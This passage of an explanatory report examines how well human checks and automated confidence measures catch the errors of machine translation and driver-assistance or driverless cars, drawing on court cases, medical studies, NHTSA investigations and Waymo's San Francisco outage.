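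Nobody has measured $H_w$ or $H_0$, and the formula leaves out a difference between them. A patient given instructions in English that she can't read knows she can't read them and may ask a pharmacist or her son, but a patient given a fluent translation with the wrong dose has no reason to ask. Khoong and colleagues suggested also giving patients the English text, with a warning that the translation may contain mistakes. A bilingual relative or the next doctor could then at least notice a discrepancy.

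Carreras Tartak and colleagues point out that clinicians often use tools such as Google Translate informally, without any record that the hospital could audit. Patients can do the same on their phones. If a hospital doesn't approve a machine translation system, staff and patients may therefore use an unapproved one that nobody has tested on medical instructions.

Khoong also acknowledges that no study has yet shown whether machine translation changes the quality of care. The discharge studies measured errors in the translated text but didn't track whether patients took the wrong dose, or came back sooner because the translation let them read the warning signs.

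### Live conversation, and consent to a search

All of these studies tested written translation out of English, but a doctor also needs the patient's answers translated into English. Good scores on Spanish leaflets don't show that an app would correctly translate a patient's account of when the pain started. Spoken language adds speech-recognition errors, and the conversation moves on before anyone can check a sentence. But a speaker can rephrase when the listener looks confused.

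At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting pulled over Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen and answered aloud. In this way Wolting learned where he was going and whose car it was, but by one interpreter's count, Cruz-Zamora indicated nine times that he didn't understand. These facts come from federal judge Carlos Murguia's 2018 opinion in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*.

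Wolting then typed a request to search the car. Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car?" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, but *buscar* means "to look for". When the interpreter used Google Translate to turn the Spanish back into English, the result was "Can I find the car?" Wolting also pointed to his eyes and then to the car. He testified that Cruz-Zamora agreed. He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

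Under US law, police may search without a warrant if the person consents, but the government has to prove that the consent was unequivocal, specific and freely given. The patrol car's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora saying "Yeah... yeah. Go. Yes." Nobody kept a record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, so the court couldn't tell what question Cruz-Zamora was answering. Murguia ruled that the government hadn't proved consent and barred it from using the drugs as evidence.

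The government had argued that the trooper relied on Google Translate in good faith. It also pointed out that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a live interpreter either, but an interpreter can notice that the driver is confused, clear up the misunderstanding and later testify about what each person said. Murguia thought an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask a driver's name or destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable options were available.

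Courts also consider whether the driver understood the request, not just whether the translation was right. In *United States v. Salas Antuna*, a 2017 Texas case, an officer also used *buscar*, but the court allowed the evidence. The officer had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver had responded by opening it, so there was better evidence that the driver understood.

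In a later case against a defendant named Ramirez-Mendoza, Google Translate used *registrar*, an ordinary Spanish verb for searching a car and a better choice than *buscar*. The court still rejected the consent because prosecutors had offered no evidence of what *registrar* means and the recording contained other garbled translations, according to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*. The court in the earlier case had accepted consent requested with *buscar*, so counting court defeats is not a reliable way to count mistranslations.

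### An arrest, and two asylum claims

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post, a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and that police released the man after several hours. Anyone who read Arabic could have caught the error immediately, but the false translation looked plausible enough beside the bulldozer that nobody asked an Arabic reader to check it.

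Mistakes in asylum papers can take much longer to find, because officials test a claim partly by whether the applicant's accounts agree, and a mistranslation can look like dishonesty. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that an American court had refused an Afghan woman's claim because her written statement didn't match her interview. She had described going through an event alone, but a translator working on her case found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement, which still made sense on its own.

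In the British case of an Egyptian asylum seeker known as AA, a witness used machine translation, but no mistranslation was proven. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, quotes the First-tier Tribunal's decision of 5 October 2026. The witness had written a letter saying that AA belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, and told the judge that his daughter had translated it from Arabic. The judge then noticed a stray sentence near the end that offered to adapt the text into a formal affidavit, with the words "let me know and I can adjust it". When asked about it, the witness said that he had translated the letter with ChatGPT and that his daughter had compared the result with his Arabic.

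The judge criticised AA's solicitors for filing the letter without noticing the sentence. Nobody argued that using ChatGPT made the letter less reliable, given the daughter's check, so the case doesn't settle how much weight a tribunal should give to such a translation. But it shows how easily a machine translation can pass through a legal process undetected. The solicitors and the witness had all let the letter through, and the judge found out only because the model had added something that plainly didn't belong, whereas a changed date or pronoun would have left no such clue.

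### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Nobody collects translation errors in a register comparable to the federal crash reports for automated driving, and nobody counts the translations that were correct. Hospitals may record some errors in their own safety systems, and courts describe others in their rulings.

The known cases are also unusual because someone checked the translation. Cruz-Zamora had a lawyer with a reason to challenge it, a camera recording and two professional interpreters. The Afghan woman had a translator who went back to her original statement. A patient who follows a mistranslated instruction may have none of these, and if she comes back sicker, her doctor may conclude that she ignored the advice. The cases show that machine translation has led to a wrongful arrest and damaged a legal claim. But because most errors are never checked this way, neither the number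 nor the seriousness of the known cases shows how common errors or serious harm are.

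## Can a person catch the machine's mistakes?

Companies and hospitals often guard against a machine's errors by having a person check its work. A driver watches the road while the car steers, or a doctor looks over a translated leaflet. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why such checks often fail. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, but the problem arises wherever a machine does the routine work and a person has to step in when it goes wrong.

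### Why a better machine can have a worse supervisor

Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching a plant run itself may control it like a beginner. She has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for how the plant was running.

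Attention is another problem. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down readings without taking them in.

As a result, a machine can improve while the combination of machine and supervisor gets worse. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes a dangerous error every 100 miles, and a wary driver catches 999 out of every 1,000. One error gets past both of them every 100,000 miles. A new version makes an error only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has relaxed and now catches half. One error then gets through every 20,000 miles, five times as often as before. (The numbers are invented. If the driver still caught 95%, the new version would be twice as safe as the old one.)

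Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely intervene. She thought training was not enough for failures that develop within seconds, which the system must respond to reliably by itself. If it can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build it.

### Drivers who stopped watching

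Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them for reasons such as too little data or the other driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

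Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of these frontal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard can stop in roughly 105 metres. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. One second of hard braking slows a car only from 65 mph to about 50.

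These drivers had passed Tesla's attention check, which relied largely on detecting force on the steering wheel. Like Bainbridge's log, the check measured something a person can do without paying attention. In one of the crashes, in North Carolina in March 2023, a Tesla traveling at highway speed hit a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

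The design also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. In rival systems that NHTSA tested, lane-keeping paused when the driver nudged the wheel, then resumed by itself. In a Tesla, the wheel resisted, and enough force switched off the steering assistance while the car kept controlling its own speed. Some drivers apparently switched it off without realising. Of 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

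Crash files can't show how often supervision works, because they leave out drivers who brake in time. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly sent the company crash data only when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. The investigation therefore shows that drivers often failed to supervise in these crashes, but not whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

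In 2024, insurance researchers at IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported no convincing evidence from Nissan and BMW cars that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. Any lack of extra benefit may be partly because partial automation, unlike emergency braking, gives the driver less to do.

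### After the recall

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer which functions were on. By January 2026 it had updated nearly 99% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure drivers' attention.

Within months, NHTSA began to doubt the remedy. It opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after 20 further crashes and some worrying preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Drivers who find extra reminders annoying are presumably the most likely to decline them, and some of those drivers need the reminders most.

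The agency has since begun investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also handles city streets. The version Tesla sells to car owners is still Level 2. One inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It covers 2.9 million vehicles, and by December NHTSA was looking into 62 complaints (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Many drivers said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

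Another inquiry concerns glare, fog and dust, which can blind the cameras FSD depends on. The system is supposed to detect when it can't see well and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA advanced the inquiry to a later stage in March 2026. In July it wrote to Tesla that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

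A driver could in principle notice the fog without an alert, but someone who has watched FSD handle darkness and rain has little way of knowing how much fog is too much for it. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a driver gets no obvious sign of failure from a system that drives on smoothly until a second before impact.

The crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used heavily redacted federal records to report three more deadly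 crashes with one of the systems engaged. That doesn't show that the system caused the crashes, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to find out whether it did.

### How long a handover takes

At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. How long this takes depends greatly on the circumstances. In simulator studies of urgent situations, drivers take about three seconds on average. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers under no time pressure in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers who had been reading a magazine generally took longer than those who had been monitoring the car.

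An average takeover time is a poor basis for design, because the drivers who are slow to take over are the ones who crash. A driver can also have their hands on the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. UN Regulation 157, which sets international rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, generally requires the car to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after requesting a takeover before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rules allow, it travels about 360 metres in that time.

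Ten seconds to take over would have been too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's test, though they would probably have reacted faster to a real alarm. A ten-second warning is also no use when a child runs into the road two seconds ahead of the car. The rules therefore require the car to handle emergencies itself, as Bainbridge recommended for fast failures. The human driver is a backup for problems the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway.

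### Asking someone far away

A driverless car has no driver to take over, but it can contact a remote assistant for help. She typically sees the car's camera views and a computer-drawn picture of its surroundings. She can answer a question or suggest a path while the car keeps steering and braking. If the car can wait safely, a delay of a few seconds matters much less than it would if she were driving the car remotely.

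The Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 had been waiting safely. NTSB investigators found that it was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which faced it across an undivided road in clear daylight. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before the assistant gave the wrong answer.

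Without the assistant's answer, the car would have stayed where it was for longer. The human check turned a correct action into an illegal one. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined why the assistant got it wrong. One guess is that traffic passing the bus made its signals look as if they were off.

As the case shows, a car that always does what the assistant tells it will be right on those questions exactly as often as the assistant is. Asking helps only if the assistant is right more often than the car would have been. A car that has already stopped for a bus is probably right, so its software could require stronger evidence for "go" than for "stay", such as a second person's agreement. The drawback is that more cars would stand in the road for no reason.

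Staffing determines how much attention each question gets. In November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. These are one defunct company's own figures, and they don't include how often the assistants were wrong, which is the most important number for safety.

### Who can check a translation?

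Someone checking a translated leaflet, unlike a driver, is not under time pressure. But most people who handle the leaflet can read only one of the two languages, so they can't compare the translation with the original.

A professional translator can find an omission or a reversed instruction by comparing the two texts, but she may not know that the doctor typed the wrong dose. A clinician who reads only English can spot a wrong dose in the original but cannot directly judge the translation. A patient who reads only the translation will notice nonsense, such as the warning about "changes in poetry" in the Seattle study, but not a wrong number in a fluent sentence.

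Brewster and colleagues tested the first kind of check with 20 discharge instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had written in their own words. They compared three versions in six languages: one by ChatGPT-4o, one by a professional translator working from scratch, and one by a different professional who corrected ChatGPT's output. The 42 evaluators, who didn't know which version was which, were translators, clinicians and family caregivers.

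The corrected versions were generally as good as the professional ones or better. Evaluators preferred the corrected version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4% of the time. In Armenian, average quality on a five-point scale was 2.4 for ChatGPT alone, 3.6 for the professional version and 3.9 for the corrected one. Correcting was also usually much quicker than translating.

| Language | Minutes to translate from scratch | Minutes to correct ChatGPT-4o |
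|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| Armenian | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Bengali | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Chinese | 18.8 | 7.4 |
| Somali | 21.0 | 3.9 |
| Spanish | 16.5 | 9.0 |
| All six | 16.8 | 7.1 |

Translators' working time fell by 58% in the study, whereas in the 1960s post-editing took slightly longer than ordinary translation. The study didn't measure cost, and a hospital's bill depends on how the agency charges. The times also exclude the wait before anyone starts work.

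The Somali figure looks less reassuring than the rest. ChatGPT's raw Armenian and Somali translations were among its worst. The Armenian editor spent 11 minutes per text, and the result was better than the professional version. The Somali editor spent under four, and the result scored below the professional version on preserving information and on fluency. The Somali editor may have trusted the machine's draft too much, but the gap could also come from differences between the individual translators, and the Somali scores were still high. Even so, a hospital that rewarded its editors for speed could encourage them to check drafts less carefully.

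### Checking a language you can't read

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested how well doctors can judge machine translations into a language they don't know. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. For each translation, the physician decided whether to give it to a patient who read only Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

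All 65 physicians first decided without help. Then 30 of them saw a *quality estimate*, a computer's prediction, in one of three grades, of how well the translation had kept the meaning. The other 35 saw a *back-translation*, the Chinese translated back into English by the same software.

The researchers scored each decision by whether it was right and how confident the physician was, so a confident mistake lowered the score the most. Quality estimates raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation made no significant difference (7.9 to 8.6). If these are percentages, as the scoring formula suggests, a physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100, so neither group did well.

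On the dangerous sentences, however, back-translation was far better.

| Instruction (shortened) | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart two epilepsy drugs, with a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics, one twice and one four times a day | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
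| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality estimates were too high. The software gave one of its top two grades to seven of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater risk. A physician who reads that a translation "retains most of the meaning" can't tell whether the missing part is a pleasantry or a dose, but with a back-translation she can at least look for the dose.

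Part of back-translation's advantage may have come from making physicians more suspicious, though, because those who used it did worse than the other group on good translations. A physician who rejected every translation would catch every error, but patients would receive only English. The two aids lead to different mistakes, so Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining them.

The experiment also made checking easier than it is in a hospital. Nearly half of the translations were faulty, because the researchers had chosen difficult sentences. A doctor who sees one bad sentence in fifty has much less reason to stay alert. This is the problem Bainbridge described, and improving the translation system would make it worse because errors would be rarer.

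### How back-translation hides an error

A back-translation can match the original even when the translation is wrong. Suppose a program mistranslates a doctor's phrase "the right eye" into Spanish as *el ojo correcto* (the correct eye). *Correcto* can go back into English as "right", so the doctor sees her own words again and approves the translation. Using a different program for the back-translation might not help, because "right" is a legitimate translation of *correcto*.

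A return translation can also make a correct sentence look wrong. *Tome una tableta* is good Spanish for "Take one tablet", but *tomar* can also mean "to drink". If the return translation is "Drink one tablet", the doctor may reject the Spanish even though it was correct.

How much comfort a clean back-translation gives depends on how often it exposes errors. Let $m$ be the share of translations with a serious error, $r$ the share of those errors that the back-translation reveals, and $f$ the share of good translations that it makes look bad. Among the translations that look fine, the share with a serious error is

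$$\frac{m(1-r)}{m(1-r)+(1-m)(1-f)}$$

Khoong and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in 8% of Chinese sentences in 2019, so take $m=0.08$, and suppose that back-translation wrongly flags 20% of good sentences ($f=0.2$). If it reveals 80% of the harmful errors ($r=0.8$), about 2% of the approved sentences are still potentially harmful. If it reveals only 30%, the figure is about 7%, close to the 8% with no check. Nobody knows $r$ for most languages and systems.

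### When a human check adds protection

A check protects people only if the checker has the information to recognise an error, enough time and skill to act on it, and the authority to stop the output. The safety operator in Uber's fatal Tempe crash had a view of the road and the authority to brake, but she was watching a television show. A physician who can't read Chinese can't recognise errors in a Chinese translation, even with plenty of time.

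The authority to reject a machine's output is easy to overlook because it usually exists on paper. A doctor is allowed to withhold a doubtful translation, but if the only alternative is a leaflet in English, she has a strong reason to hand it over anyway. Her authority becomes useful when the hospital can offer another option, such as a translator who answers within the hour.

Anyone relying on a human check can also measure it. A hospital could slip known errors into a practice batch of translations, count how many its editors find, and destroy the batch afterwards. Car makers can do much the same in a simulator. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. The batch has to be large to give a precise estimate. An editor who finds 18 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval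 runs from about 68% to 99%, so she might be missing nearly one error in three.

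## Can the system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

People can't check every output closely, so it would help if the system could pick out the doubtful ones. Most learned systems already produce numbers that seem suited to this. A detector might give "school bus" a probability of 0.9, and a translation system assigns a probability to every token it writes. These numbers are useful only if they match how often the system is right.

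### What 90% confidence should mean

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the outputs to which it gives 90% confidence, 90% should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

If a detector labels 1,000 objects with 90% confidence and only 700 labels are right, it is overconfident. Developers can often correct this by measuring the gap on held-out examples and rescaling the probabilities.

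A calibrated system can still be no help in finding errors. If a translation system gets 98% of sentences right and gives every sentence 98% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to find the other 2%. Another weakness of token probabilities is that they partly measure how predictable the wording is. If a sentence has four equally good Spanish translations, none can get much more than 25%, while a stock phrase with the wrong meaning might get 90%.

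Rescaling also fails on inputs unlike the training data, because training constrains the network's behaviour only on inputs like its examples. Suppose a detector must choose between "school bus" and "truck", and has learned to rely mainly on the amount of yellow in the image. For an ordinary school bus, "school bus" scores 3 points higher than "truck", which converts to a probability of 95%. For a huge yellow crane, with far more yellow than any bus in the examples, the lead is 8 points, or 99.97%. The detector is more confident about the crane than about the bus, even though the crane belongs to neither category. It can't give both categories a low probability, because the two must add up to 1.

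### Finding the doubtful cases

One remedy is to train several networks from different random starting parameters and compare their answers. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but they often disagree on unfamiliar ones. The 2017 paper *Arguing Machines* tested a version of this in a car by running a second steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot and treating a large disagreement as a reason to alert the driver. But networks that learned from the same recordings can share a mistake, so five networks trained on Californian roads might all wrongly drive past a school bus in Texas.

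Another remedy is to test whether the input is unusual. Software can compare the network's internal vector for a new image with its vectors for the training images, and flag the image if the nearest ones are too far away. The threshold is hard to set. If it lets through 99% of ordinary images, a car that processes ten images a second will get a false alarm about every ten seconds. A system may also handle an unusual input correctly, or fail on one that looks ordinary, such as the five-lane road in Texas.

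*Conformal prediction* gives a range of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the correct one. Suppose a car predicts where a cyclist will be in two seconds. Its developers collect 99 cases that they didn't use in training, measure how far each prediction was from the cyclist's actual position, and sort the errors. If the 90th smallest is 1.4 metres, the car draws a circle of that radius around each new prediction. The cyclist will be inside the circle at least 90% of the time.

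This works because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an acceptable miss rate of $\alpha$, the developers use the error at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The method needs no assumptions about how the network works, but the new case and the calibration cases must be like random draws from the same source. If the developers collected the calibration cases in dry weather and it snows, cyclists may wobble more, and the circle could contain the cyclist only 60% of the time without looking any different. The 90% guarantee is also an average over all cases, so if a tenth of them occur on wet nights, the circle could miss the cyclist in every one of those and still meet the guarantee.

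### Sending only the doubtful translations to a person

In translation, *quality estimation* means predicting how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. Developers train estimators on translations that people have rated. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two evaluation models built this way at Google Translate from Gemma 3, an openly available language model. One predicts the overall score that human raters would give. The other lists the faulty passages with a severity and category for each, and quotes some of the surrounding text to show which occurrence of a word like "one" or "not" it means.

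An organisation can then release the translations that score well and send the rest to a translator. Suppose a system translates 10,000 segments, usually sentences, and 200 contain errors. The estimator flags 1,000 segments, including 140 of the 200 with errors, and translators correct those. Of the 9,000 segments released without review, 60 contain errors, so their error rate is 0.67%, compared with 2% for the full set. Translators read a tenth of the segments and find an error in about one in seven.

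If $e$ is the original error rate, $r$ the share of errors that the estimator catches and $f$ the share of segments it flags, the error rate in the unflagged segments is

$$\frac{e(1-r)}{1-f}$$

Flagging a tenth of the segments at random would catch a tenth of the errors and leave the error rate among the rest at 2%. The estimator therefore helps only to the extent that it finds errors better than chance.

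In a low-resource language, an estimator may be only slightly better than chance, because it has few rated translations to learn from and the ratings may be poor. The WMT25 raters for Maasai, for example, hardly agreed with one another. The table compares the estimator above, which finds errors at seven times the chance rate, with one that finds them at only twice the chance rate.

| 10,000 segments, 1,000 flagged | Errors at the start | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate in unflagged text |
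|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good estimator | 200 | 140 | 60 | 0.67% |
| Weak estimator | 200 | 40 | 160 | 1.8% |
| Weak estimator and weak translator | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 | 13.3% |

The last row is more realistic, because a shortage of text usually hurts the translation system as well. The human translators' checks look productive in that row because 30% of the segments they check contain errors, but more than one in eight of the released segments is still wrong. A hospital that saw only the flagged segments could not know this.

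### How well estimators find errors

WMT (2025), the annual evaluation described earlier, also ran a contest in which systems marked the faulty passages in translations across 15 language pairs. The organisers used the human raters' marks as the correct answers. Each system's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the text it marked was faulty) and recall (how much of the faulty text it marked). *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026), which applies the same method to speech, explains that precision and recall are counted in characters and that a system gets half credit for finding an error but giving it the wrong severity.

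Suppose raters marked 20 characters as a major error, and a system marked 30 characters, including those 20, as a minor one. Without the severity rule, the system's precision would be 20/30, its recall 1 and its F1 0.8. The rule lowers the F1 to 0.4. A hospital that held back only sentences the system marked as having major errors would still have released this one.

Juraska and colleagues report that their passage-finding model was competitive with XCOMET, a strong existing system that the organisers supplied as a baseline, but they don't claim it was clearly better. In the related contest to predict quality scores, one team reached the top five with a reworked baseline from 2022. The findings paper by Alon Lavie and colleagues, listed in WMT's proceedings, has the subtitle "Linguistic Diversity is Challenging and References Still Help". In practice, the languages where users most need a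 warning are often the hardest to assess, and a patient's leaflet sent for machine translation has no reference translation to compare the output with.

None of this measures how well estimators find rare critical errors. WMT defined a major error as one that affects meaning or usability and a minor error as one that doesn't, with no separate level for errors that could injure someone. XCOMET has a "critical" label, but *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* accepts either "major" or "critical" as a match for a major error. A character count, like BLEU, penalises a lost negation only lightly, since the Spanish *no* has just two letters.

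*Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as translation evaluators, calculates precision and recall separately for severe errors. A severe error counts as found even if the evaluator rated it as trivial, so the recall figure could overstate how many severe errors a hospital would stop. The evidence from medicine is discouraging, because in the experiment with physicians who couldn't read Chinese, the software gave good grades to most of the riskier translations.

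Even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms, because critical errors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 segments contain a critical error, and the detector flags 9 of those along with 5% of the rest, translators will have to read about 500 harmless segments to find the 9 dangerous ones.

### When a car reaches its limits

A driverless car has to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. It can easily compare its position with the edge of the permitted area and monitor its own sensors for faults. Weather is harder to assess, but the car can use forecasts and signs such as a drop in the number of lidar pulses returning from distant objects, which suggests fog.

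The hardest limits are those the car must recognise by interpreting the scene. A rule against entering closed lanes does nothing if the software doesn't register the cones as a closure. Detection isn't enough either, since the Waymo car that met floodwater on a 40 mph road had detected it but kept going.

Once a Level 4 car determines that it can't continue, it must reach a *minimal risk condition* without help. This means stopping in the least risky way available, which may be parking, pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in the lane. A car whose cameras are blinded shouldn't keep driving to find a parking space, but a minor fault doesn't justify stopping in fast traffic. The software can choose badly, as Cruise's did when it pulled over with a woman under the car.

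### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it's safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

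In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended rides at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. (The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is for stops, and one car can stop several times.)

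One driverless car waiting two minutes at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds of such stops during a blackout in San Francisco obstructed emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor texting Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck. The city thinks its records miss many incidents, though it also finds it hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the outage.

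A queue can grow quickly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. As an invented example, suppose 20 assistants each answer one request a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes. Doubling the staff would prevent this queue, but half of them would have little to do on a normal day. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives Waymo's actual staff as 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Stalled robotaxis also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS points out that such a jam is difficult to clear if remote staff deal with each car separately.

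Waymo's main repair lets it tell its cars when a whole region has lost power, so that they needn't contact remote staff at every dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is normally dead, and the cameras fail to see a lit lamp one time in 1,000. When a car sees no light, the probability that the signal is dead is then only about 50%, so asking for help is sensible. In a blackout that has put out 90% of the signals, that probability rises above 99.9%. The same image therefore justifies far more confidence, provided that Waymo keeps its record of the blackout up to date as the power returns.

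That repair doesn't help with other causes of mass stoppages. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan after what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). On 4 July, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco, some until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

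According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, California now requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Companies must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, though this rule helps only if the cars can still move.

### Holding back a translation

A car at 30 mph covers 13 metres every second, so its software must act on a doubtful detection almost at once, and even stopping has risks. A translation program can hold back a doubtful translation of a leaflet until someone has read it. It can therefore use slower checks, such as running several models or translating the text back, and can tolerate many more false alarms.

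But holding back translations also requires enough translators to correct them. Brewster and colleagues measured an average of 7.1 minutes per text, so one translator can correct about eight discharge instructions an hour. If a hospital's estimator flagged 12 an hour, nearly 30 would be waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. Some patients would go home with English instructions, and staff would be under pressure to raise the threshold for flagging. The hospital could instead have an interpreter explain the most urgent instructions by phone and send the written translation later.

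## What would have to be shown before driverless cars are relied on more widely?

On the streets of a few cities, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. Wider reliance would mean accepting driverless cars in new cities, on freeways, and from companies with much shorter records. It would also mean judging the risk of fatal crashes, which are so rare that even Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to measure it reliably.

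### The arithmetic of rare deaths

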